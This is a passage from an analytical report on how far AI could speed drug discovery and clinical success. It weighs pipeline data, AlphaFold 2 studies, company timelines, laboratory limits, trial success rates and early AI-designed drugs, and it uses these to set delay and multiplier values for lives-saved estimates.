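The numbers mostly support the contrast between a growing pipeline and steady approvals. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) counts 13,718 drugs in development worldwide in 2016 and 22,940 in January 2026, an increase of 67%. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports an average of about 47 novel drug approvals a year for 2016–2025, with 46 in 2025. A larger pipeline does not quickly produce more approvals, so an estimate that counts extra candidates as extra treatments in the same year is wrong.

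It is much less clear whether the extra candidates will produce approvals later. A drug that entered its first human trial in 2020 would reach approval in 2029 on the reference path. Annual approvals also rose more over the longer record than over the last decade alone. The FDA reports an average of 38 approvals a year since 2007, which implies about 29 a year for 2007–2015. Approvals rose by about 60% from that period to the next. The pipeline, measured five years before each period to allow for the lag, grew by 68%, so the two increased by similar amounts.

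Approvals have not kept pace with the pipeline over the last decade. They were only 4% higher in 2021–2025 than in 2016–2020, although the pipeline five years earlier had grown by 43%. But annual approvals ranged from 22 to 59, so comparing two five-year averages can't establish whether a larger pipeline leads to more approvals. Approvals may also be picking up. *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (Hume, 2026) counts 46 by mid-October, which puts the year on pace to come close to the 2018 record of 59.

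Pipeline size is a poor measure of the supply of candidates. It equals the number of drugs entering each year multiplied by the time they stay, so slower trials make the pipeline bigger even if no more drugs enter. Lloyd counts 4,488 new entrants in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024. A delay in removing inactive drugs inflated his 2025 pipeline total, so he thinks the total has probably been fairly flat for several years. Almost half of the drugs in that total have not reached human trials. The Government of Canada's *Trends in the global drug development pipeline, 2021–2025*, which uses another database and definition, counts only 10,134 new medicines in development in March 2025.

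The approval count is also incomplete, because it leaves out products that go through the FDA's separate centre for biologics, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. Including them raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. Lloyd also expects 2025 to turn out to be the best year ever for drug launches worldwide.

Even a correct count of drug candidates is a poor measure of how many new ideas they contain, because many candidates share a target. Formation Bio reports that companies now typically develop seven or eight drugs against each target, up from two or three 20 years ago. In 2025, more than 100 programmes aimed at PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, and more than 100 at GLP-1, a target in diabetes and obesity. A hundredth drug against the same target may be safer or cheaper than the others, but it probably won't postpone many deaths that the others couldn't.

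The main reason for caution in applying the test case to AI is that it shows what happened when human researchers produced more candidates, many of them similar. If AI only produces more candidates like these, the past is a good guide. If it finds unknown targets, or candidates much more likely to work, approvals could rise without any increase in trial capacity. The industry does not yet expect a large increase of either kind. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites survey data suggesting that new development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

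### Entering a delay and a multiplier

A lives-saved estimate should list the delay and the throughput multiplier separately. The delay is the total number of years that the steps will still take once powerful AI exists. The multiplier is the number of useful new treatments that reach patients each year after that delay, divided by the number today. It equals the growth in capacity at the stage that grows least, adjusted for any change in the success rate. With ten times as many candidates, three times the trial capacity and an unchanged success rate, the multiplier is 3. The delay goes directly into the lives-saved formula, while the multiplier helps determine how large the treatable share becomes and how quickly it grows.

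A single speedup number is not enough to estimate both the delay before the first AI-designed drug reaches the market and the increase in new drugs per year. If discovery becomes ten times faster, trials take as long as they do now and trial capacity triples, the delay is 9.5 years and the number of new drugs per year is multiplied by 3. Using 10 for both would put the first drug on the market after 1.4 years, even though trials are no faster. Using 1.5, the speedup of the whole path when only discovery is ten times faster, would raise the number of new drugs from 80 a year to only 120, however much trial capacity grows.

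## Discovery and laboratory experiments

The first 5 years of the reference path, from choosing a target to the first human trial, involve four kinds of work. Researchers think, which includes reading, analysing data and deciding which protein to pursue. They design molecules and experiments. They handle materials, which includes pipetting liquids, making compounds and looking after animals. They also wait for living things to grow, age or fall ill. AI has clearly shortened the thinking and designing. There is much less evidence that it has shortened the handling, and almost none that it has shortened the waiting.

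*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes a drug that needed all four. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers disabled an HIV enzyme called protease and found that the virus particles were no longer infectious. Structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it. Regulators approved one of them, saquinavir, in 1995. Today an AI could predict the shape in minutes and propose molecules within days, but someone would still have to show in living cells that the virus needs the enzyme.

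### AlphaFold 2 and researchers' output

AlphaFold 2 has the best-measured effect of any AI system in biology. Working out one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes for 365,000 proteins for free, including almost all human ones, and a year later the predictions covered more than 200 million proteins.

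Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, used data on 5 million publications, patents and protein structures to compare scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. They identified users by their citations and matched researchers with similar earlier records. Users submitted 45–49% more experimentally measured structures, but published only 2.5% more papers. Laboratories published 5.1% more, which was only marginally significant.

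A large gain on one task therefore came with a small gain in finished research, perhaps because measuring a structure is only one of many steps in producing a paper. Paper counts are a crude measure, though, and papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received about 29% more citations.

The study can't establish that AlphaFold 2 caused any of this. Well-funded, productive scientists may have adopted it first, and citing a tool doesn't show that a scientist uses it daily. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the study for a rise of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the 45–49% figure covers all the structures that users submitted, not only novel ones.

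Hill and Stein counted experimental structures across the whole field, rather than by individual user, from 2017 to early 2024 and found the rate almost unchanged after AlphaFold 2. The two results are compatible because if a fifth of structural biologists used the tool and each submitted 45% more, the field's total would rise by only 9%, and by less if those people would have become more productive anyway. The field-wide result is the better guide for estimating lives saved, since that estimate concerns medicine as a whole.

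AlphaFold 2 changed what scientists study more than how much they produce. Basic research on proteins whose structures were previously unknown grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, an analysis of 245,396 experimental structures, similarly found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release.

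So far, this shift has not reached drug development. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. They found no shift over three years towards the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold 2 had revealed. The data are noisy and leave out most of the tests that drug companies run privately. Still, the likely explanation is that a protein's shape doesn't show whether the protein matters in a disease, and more basic research is needed to find that out.

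### Why protein structure was an easy case

Amodei uses AlphaFold as his proof of principle. The publication Transformer pointed out that AlphaFold had a clean databank, a defined output and a ready way to check its predictions. Few other problems in biology offer all three.

Since the 1990s, scientists have had to deposit their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank before they could publish them, and it now holds about 250,000 entries. Cheap DNA sequencing has also produced hundreds of millions of protein sequences. AlphaFold 2 compares related sequences across species to infer which parts of a protein lie close together. AlphaFold 2's output is always a set of three-dimensional coordinates.

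CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, tests predictions of protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The organisers regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Winners rarely averaged above 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached almost 90 in 2020. Developers could test an idea by comparing predictions with existing measurements, without new laboratory experiments.

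*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to Amodei's essay, gives examples of harder problems. If a biologist moves a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein. When scientists deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest appeared normal. A model trained on that experiment would have no single correct answer to learn.

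Even when data exists, an AI can misuse it. Anthropic warns that an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, can ruin an analysis by taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome or treating a partial genome as complete. Better databases would prevent many of these errors, but people have to build them first.

### From target to candidate in 18 months

Company timelines are a more direct measure of the 5 years spent on discovery. OpenAI reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to choose a drug candidate within 18 months. Insilico later got an AI-designed programme into its first human trial in under 30 months. Exscientia took less than 12 months to produce the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials.

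OpenAI gives 12 to 15 years as the usual total. Subtracting the 8.3 years of clinical development leaves about 4 to 7 years before the first human trial, which is consistent with the 5 years in the reference path.

Insilico's programme took 30 months to reach its first human trial, a speedup of 2 compared with 5 years, or between 1.6 and 2.8 compared with the full range of 4 to 7 years. Dividing 5 years by Insilico's 18 months would give 3.3, but those 18 months end at the choice of a candidate, before most of the animal safety tests. The other 12 months came after AI had finished its part, so even if choosing the target and designing the molecule had taken no time, the programme would still have needed about a year to reach the trial.

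Exscientia's 12-month figure is harder to use because it covers only the production of a molecule, not the whole path from an unknown target to a trial. Neither company's figure is an average. Companies publicise their fastest programmes and rarely announce the ones they abandon after years of work.

Preclinical work can be faster still in special circumstances. In 2025 a team developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months. The doctors already knew which gene was faulty, so they didn't have to search for a target, and they were treating a single patient who urgently needed it. A heart drug meant for millions of people would need far more safety testing.

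### Protein design in two days

The strongest recent experiment on design comes from Anthropic. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which two of the company's Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a target protein. Designing a new binder has historically taken a specialist weeks or months.

The models received a detailed prompt, scientific papers, specialist design software and a lot of computing power. They worked without further scientific guidance, either for 48 hours on all targets together or 24 hours on each separately. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a large and flexible bacterial protein, bound to it. The success rate was between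 23% and 35%, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 10–15% in typical projects.

This is good evidence that AI can do expert design work in days. But Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets, and it notes that small binders like these are not a standard form of drug and that binding is only the first step towards one. The laboratory tests also still took weeks. If design took eight weeks and testing took four, cutting design to two days would make design 28 times faster but the whole cycle only about 2.8 times faster.

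The models' ability to work on many targets at once does more to increase the number of targets a laboratory can pursue than to shorten the work on each one. A laboratory with enough money for testing could pursue 15 targets in the time it used to spend on one.

A second test shows how much a speedup depends on the comparison. Claude took about 25 minutes to identify the signals and measure the purity of one chemical sample from the raw instrument files. Its results matched those of the contract laboratory that had supplied the files. A chemist usually needs half an hour to an hour, so Claude was at most 2.4 times as fast. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days to arrive, mainly because samples wait in a queue, and compared with that Claude was 230 times as fast. Eliminating the queue is a real gain, but a laboratory could also do it by hiring more chemists.

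Automated laboratories are also meant to reduce handling time. OpenAI says that "self-driving" laboratories, which combine AI with robots, cut the time needed to design, make and test something from months to days. It names LabGenius and Recursion among the companies automating this work, but gives no measured comparison. The claim is plausible for tests on molecules or fast-growing cells, but it can't apply to experiments that involve waiting for a mouse to develop a tumour.

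### 950 agents and an unexplained enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that looked much like the ones Amodei had predicted in his essay. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent noticed by eye that the DNA contained a series of repeats.

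Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with discovering the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The repeats resemble CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic had set up its own biology laboratory that spring.

The search was fast, but the laboratory work that follows is slower. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. To find out, researchers have to produce the enzymes, put them into living cells and see what changes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all the laboratory work. CRISPR took about 25 years to go from a curiosity to a general gene-editing tool. Powerful AI might greatly shorten that time, but most natural systems never become tools.

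Others also dispute who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he had worked on it for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports his suspicion that the discovery drew on his team's work, which the team had often discussed with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes him calling the discovery "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its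 biologists can't read them.

The dispute affects how much speed the case demonstrates. If people steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, some of the thinking happened before the 21 hours began. It would also be wrong to divide Mestre's four years by 21 hours and claim a speedup of 1,700, because his team did more in those years than spot a pattern, and the agents' time includes no experiments. The case is evidence of a very high speedup in searching existing data, but it provides no evidence yet about the rest of discovery.

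### Physical limits in the laboratory

Many experiments can't go faster than cells grow. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Turning one cell into a million takes about 20 doublings, which is under 7 hours for the bacterium and about 20 days for the human cell. Even a routine task such as copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, because each step takes hours or a day.

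A laboratory mouse lives two to three years, so testing whether a drug extends its life takes about that long. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the publication Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. AI could plan a larger monkey study, but the monkeys would still age at the same rate.

Measuring a cell's contents usually destroys the cell, but two new methods leave it alive. Live-seq draws a tiny amount of fluid from a cell and reads the RNA in it, and a group at Caltech has engineered cells to export samples of their own RNA. Both methods measure only RNA, so they give an incomplete picture of what the cell is doing.

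Some experiments must be done in sequence, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. Suppose chemists improve a molecule over ten rounds, each with two weeks of design and six weeks of making and testing. The work takes 80 weeks. If AI cuts each design phase to a day, it still takes about 61 weeks. If the AI's designs are also good enough to reach the goal in four rounds, it takes about 25. AI can therefore save more time by reducing the number of rounds than by speeding up design in each round. For this reason, the higher hit rates in Anthropic's binder test may matter more than the 48 hours.

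Robots could work day and night, but they don't yet have the dexterity for many laboratory tasks. Factory robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements, whereas a biologist has to hold a wriggling mouse pup or feel that an electrode is in the wrong place. Kimmel says no machine can reproduce the human hand. He thinks superintelligence combined with better hardware could help, while Transformer expects advances in robotics to take years or decades.

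Robots also have to detect problems that nobody told them to look for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have needed to detect the oily film in the dish and identify it as a fault.

### McCarty's proposals for faster experiments

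McCarty accepts most of these limits but thinks many of them can be eased, including growth rates and the price of DNA. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. Making DNA cost about $20 per base, or letter, in 2000 and costs about 10 cents now, but the price has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, or $300 of DNA, so testing thousands of designs is expensive.

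The last column of the table is an assessment of each proposal, not McCarty's own.

| Proposal | Possible gain | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Use faster-growing bacteria, or copy DNA without living cells | A day or two saved per experiment | Suggestions for genes to change or remove; people still have to grow and test the strains |
| Make DNA 100 times cheaper | DNA for a large protein at $3 instead of $300 | Ideas for better enzymes and chemistry, but not the factories |
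| Automate protein production and testing in central facilities | More designs tested per scientist | Planning and analysis; the robots remain the harder part |
| Build instruments that follow cells over time | Better data from each experiment | Image analysis and help with design; people have to build and validate the hardware |
| Predict results with computer models | Fewer experiments | The models themselves, once enough good data exists |

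AI can contribute most to the last proposal. Cultivarium, a non-profit, has trained a model that reads a microbe's genome and predicts how to grow it. It correctly predicted oxygen tolerance 92% of the time and the best temperature 73% of the time, but Cultivarium had to collect the growth data first. The most ambitious version, a "virtual cell" that simulates everything a real one does, would need far more data about how cells change from moment to moment.

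McCarty doesn't think AI is necessary to solve the bottlenecks he discusses, though he expects it to help solve them sooner. Some of the gain from solving them therefore belongs in the no-AI baseline.

### Values for the 5 discovery years

No study has measured how the 5 years divide among the four kinds of work across typical drug programmes, so the split below is an assumption. An estimator with data on a particular disease should replace it. The other columns give the time each kind of work would take with powerful AI.

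| Kind of work | Today | Low speedup | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Designing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Handling materials | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for living things | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5 years | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Speedup factor | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

The low value assumes that AI halves the time spent on thinking and designing but doesn't speed up laboratory work. This is plausible even for an AI that outperforms top experts, because AlphaFold 2 made predicting a protein's shape almost instant but hardly changed the number of measured structures the field produced. In the middle case, thinking and designing take almost no time, automation halves the time spent on hands-on laboratory work, and better designs cut waiting time by about a third by making some rounds of experiments unnecessary. The average programme would then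 take slightly less than Insilico's 30 months.

The high value requires capable laboratory robots and reliable substitutes for many animal experiments. The whole stage would then take a year, about as long as Insilico needed just to get from a candidate to a trial. Making only the thinking and designing instant would give a speedup of just 1.7, because the other work would take as long as before.

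Someone who agrees with Amodei could enter a speedup of 10 instead of 5. By Amdahl's law, the 14-year path would then fall only slightly further, to 9.5 years instead of 10. The choice between speedups of 1.25 and 2.5 matters more, because it moves the first new treatments by two years.

An estimate is probably inflated if its discovery speedup comes from a single famous programme. Suppose a company runs ten programmes, of which one reaches human trials in 30 months and the other nine take 54. The average is about 52 months, which is 1.2 times as fast as the usual 60, but using only the fastest programme gives a speedup of 2. The apparent speedup rises to 3.3 if the estimate instead compares the 18 months Insilico took to choose a drug candidate with the usual 60 months to reach human trials.

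## Whether candidates that look good in the laboratory work in people

Faster laboratory work gets a candidate to its first human trial sooner, but it doesn't make the candidate more likely to succeed. Nearly every drug that enters human trials looked good in cells and animals, and more than nine in ten still fail. If AI could predict which ones would work, patients would get far more treatments from the same number of candidates.

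### Success rates by phase

The usual figures for how often drugs succeed in clinical trials come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database, and cover 9,704 drug programmes at 1,779 companies between 2011 and 2020. Of the drugs that entered Phase 1, 52.0% went on to Phase 2, and 28.9% of those in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3. Companies submitted 57.8% of the drugs in Phase 3 to a regulator, and regulators approved 90.6% of those. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 is eventually approved.

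Other datasets give slightly different overall success rates. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* gives 9.6% for 2006–2015, and Phase 2 again had the lowest success rate of any stage, at 30.7%. A newer analysis of 14 large companies found 10.8% for 2018–2022, but large companies may be more selective about what they test. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports no change across the industry in the latest year. So 7.9% is still a reasonable starting value.

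*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 failure rates from 25 publications. On average, 90% of drug candidates failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. The early figures often come from surveys of fewer than 100 drugs, so the dip in the 1980s may not be real. Either way, these figures provide no evidence that half a century of better science raised the success rate.

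Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug didn't work well enough, it wasn't safe, or the body didn't absorb and process it as expected. In the other cases, companies dropped the drug for commercial or strategic reasons or didn't explain why. Even if better predictions from AI prevented every biological failure, about 22% of candidates would still fail, assuming companies kept dropping drugs for other reasons as often as they do now.

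The study attributes much of the problem to animal tests. Several of its authors belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing. The failure rate alone can't prove their case, because it doesn't count the useless or dangerous drugs that animal tests kept out of trials. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) responds to a critic who considers economics and decisions made during clinical development more important causes of failure. If the critic is right, even a perfect laboratory test would prevent fewer failures than the 77% suggests.

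### What a higher success rate would add

The table follows 1,000 candidates through trials, today and in two imagined cases.

| | Today | Phase 2 success doubled | 90% success in Phases 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enter Phase 2 | 520 | 520 | 900 |
| Enter Phase 3 | 150 | 301 | 810 |
| Go to the regulator | 87 | 174 | 729 |
| Approved | 79 | 157 | 660 |
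| Success-rate multiplier | 1 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Approved if only 150 can enter Phase 3 | 79 | 79 | 122 |

The success rates of the stages multiply, so doubling Phase 2 success doubles the number of approvals per candidate. Phase 2 is the only stage where success could double, because more than half of candidates already pass each of the others. If each of the three phases had a 90% success rate, about 66% of candidates would reach patients, roughly eight times today's share. Today's share could rise at most about 12.7-fold, because every candidate would then succeed.

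Neither improvement shortens any trial. A drug that is certain to work still has to go through all three phases, so a higher success rate increases the number of drugs approved without reducing the time each one takes.

Better candidates would also require more Phase 3 trials. If 90% succeeded in each phase, 810 candidates out of 1,000 would reach Phase 3, compared with 150 today. If companies could still run only 150 Phase 3 trials, approvals would rise by just a factor of 1.6. Doubling Phase 2 success would then add no approvals, though companies would save money by running fewer Phase 2 trials. Anyone who enters a high success-rate multiplier therefore also has to assume a large expansion of Phase 3 trials.

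### Eroom's law and predictive validity

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law. Over those sixty years, it fell roughly a hundredfold. The trend may have eased since then. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 study, reports a recent increase in productivity.

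Over the same period, the tools improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Testing a set of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper. If the number of candidates were the main constraint, drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

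Scannell and Bosley think the missing factor is predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between candidates' scores in a laboratory test and the scores the same candidates would get if tried in people. The test ranks candidates perfectly when the correlation is 1 and no better than chance when it is 0.

A company that takes only its best-scoring candidates into trials can choose better ones by testing more candidates, which lets it require a higher score, or by using a more predictive test. The table below applies Scannell and Bosley's model to an invented case in which 1 candidate in 100 would work in people and both scores follow a bell curve. Each percentage is the share of chosen candidates that would work.

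| Correlation between test and result in people | Company takes the best 1 in 1,000 | Company takes the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

If the correlation between laboratory scores and results in people is 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share of top scorers that would work from 14% to 21%. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead, without extra testing, raises the share to 23%. At a correlation of 0.1, the extra testing barely helps, because the top scores mostly reflect quirks of the test.

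In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, raising the correlation between a test's results and a drug's effects in people by 0.1 improved the choice of candidates more than screening ten times as many, over much of the range they examined. They suspect that most drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as small, or wouldn't be able to detect it. They also found that adding a second test can make the choice worse if it mostly agrees with the first and is a poor predictor of effects in people. An AI trained on animal results could have this flaw, since it might only learn to predict results in animals.

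One possible explanation for Eroom's law is that laboratory models that predict well lead to good drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models predict badly. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the predictive validity of most models over time. Osteoporosis at least fits the idea that a good model helps. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and Asimov Press reports that 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase 3, compared with the usual 57.8%.

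Human genetics gives a better idea of the gains available. If people born with a weak version of some protein rarely develop a disease, a drug that blocks the protein is a more promising treatment for it. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. *ct-validation* (2026) repeated the analysis with other databases and found ratios from about 1.5 to 2.9, depending mainly on which trial records it included. Choosing only genetically supported drugs would raise the average success rate by less than these ratios, because some of today's candidates already have that support.

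A few companies have made gains of similar size. Pfizer raised its Phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53% by using biomarkers to guide its decisions, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. In a study that Filipova and colleagues include, about 22% of 102 AstraZeneca candidates from 2012–2016 succeeded, almost three times the industry's 7.9%. These results come from single companies, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what the whole industry would achieve.

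### AI-designed drugs in Phases 1 and 2

The best-known count of AI-discovered drugs is a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, which *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. They found 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with Phase 1 results, 21 had succeeded (about 87%). Only 10 had Phase 2 results, and 4 of those had succeeded.

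Ten drugs are far too few to show whether AI drugs do better than average in Phase 2. With 4 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The result is therefore compatible with a rate much lower than average or more than twice as high.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) explains the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the body. AI can learn those properties from large collections of earlier molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule fails if the target is wrong.

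Even the Phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) reports the view of Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are rarer. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional drug that acts on the same target.

Newer data from the IQVIA Institute allows a fairer comparison, because it sets small companies' AI programmes against those of similar companies. Roland reports Phase 1 success of 75% for the AI programmes over the latest three years, well above the rate for their peers. Phase 2 success was about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, and the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. If all candidates had a 75% chance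 of passing Phase 1 and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9% to 11.4%, a multiplier of 1.4.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the strongest test so far, because AI contributed both its target and its molecule. Insilico Medicine took this drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from target search to candidate in 18 months. It blocks TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring in the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the first safety trial, in 78 healthy volunteers.

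*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Phase 2a trial, an early Phase 2 study in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 adults to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. The patients continued their standard medicines.

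The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reported that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems, and that 67% of patients on the highest dose (12 of 18) completed it, compared with 88% on the placebo. The hospital that led the trial described the drug as well tolerated and said that side effects went away once patients stopped taking it (PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

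A gain in lung capacity is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But a 12-week trial with 18 people per dose can't show whether patients live longer. The Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 centres in China taking the drug or a placebo for a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

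### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In a third trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an existing drug that targets the same protein, TYK2 (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

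Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, its president of research and development, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for the compound identified in 2020. Chemists already had the simulation method, and the drug's target was known.

There is no agreed definition of an "AI-discovered" drug. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) notes that companies use the term for anything from AI help in finding a first molecule to a discovery process that AI drove throughout. A broad definition counts more successes, but many of those drugs might have existed without AI and so belong in the no-AI baseline. A narrow definition includes rentosertib and few other drugs. Many of the reported results also come from the companies themselves.

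Zasocitinib's approval would do little to change an estimate of lives saved, whichever definition applies. Psoriasis rarely kills, and a better molecule against a known target isn't evidence that AI can find the right targets for heart disease or cancer. The same caution applies to GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". Results from its two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, are expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

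### AI-designed drugs that failed

Many AI-assisted drugs have failed, often for familiar reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, which Exscientia produced in less than 12 months, did not continue after Phase 1 despite a good safety profile. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a second programme when a competitor's data suggested the approach wouldn't work. VRG50635, which Verge Genomics developed for the nerve disease ALS with the help of AI, never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

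More than 90% of all candidates fail, so a handful of failures is to be expected. These failures are evidence against the idea that today's AI makes success nearly certain, but not against the idea that it doubles the success rate, since 84% of candidates would still fail.

### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease shows that drugs can disappoint for decades even when the evidence for their target is unusually strong. The target is amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains. Rare inherited mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life.

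Mice don't normally get Alzheimer's, so researchers gave them human mutations that cause it. The mice developed amyloid clumps and memory problems, and drugs that reduced amyloid often helped them. Most such drugs failed in people. Merck's verubecestat greatly reduced the production of amyloid but didn't slow the disease. Lecanemab, which the FDA approved in 2023, clears amyloid from the brain, but in a trial of about 1,800 people it slowed decline by only 27% over 18 months.

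The mice were misleading partly because they copied only one feature of the disease and lost few nerve cells, while patients lose many. In people, amyloid builds up for 15 years or more before symptoms appear, so by the time a patient takes the drug, other damage may continue even without amyloid. Most patients are old, and many have damaged blood vessels or other abnormal proteins in their brains.

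An AI trained on every published mouse experiment would probably have predicted that amyloid drugs work well. Genetic evidence also supported that prediction, and it correctly showed that amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's disease. But it didn't show how late in the disease a drug could still help. Researchers had to treat people and follow them to learn that.

### What simulated cells can predict

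Most current "virtual cell" models predict only which genes a cell uses more or less after someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Even these predictions would help researchers choose which experiments to run.

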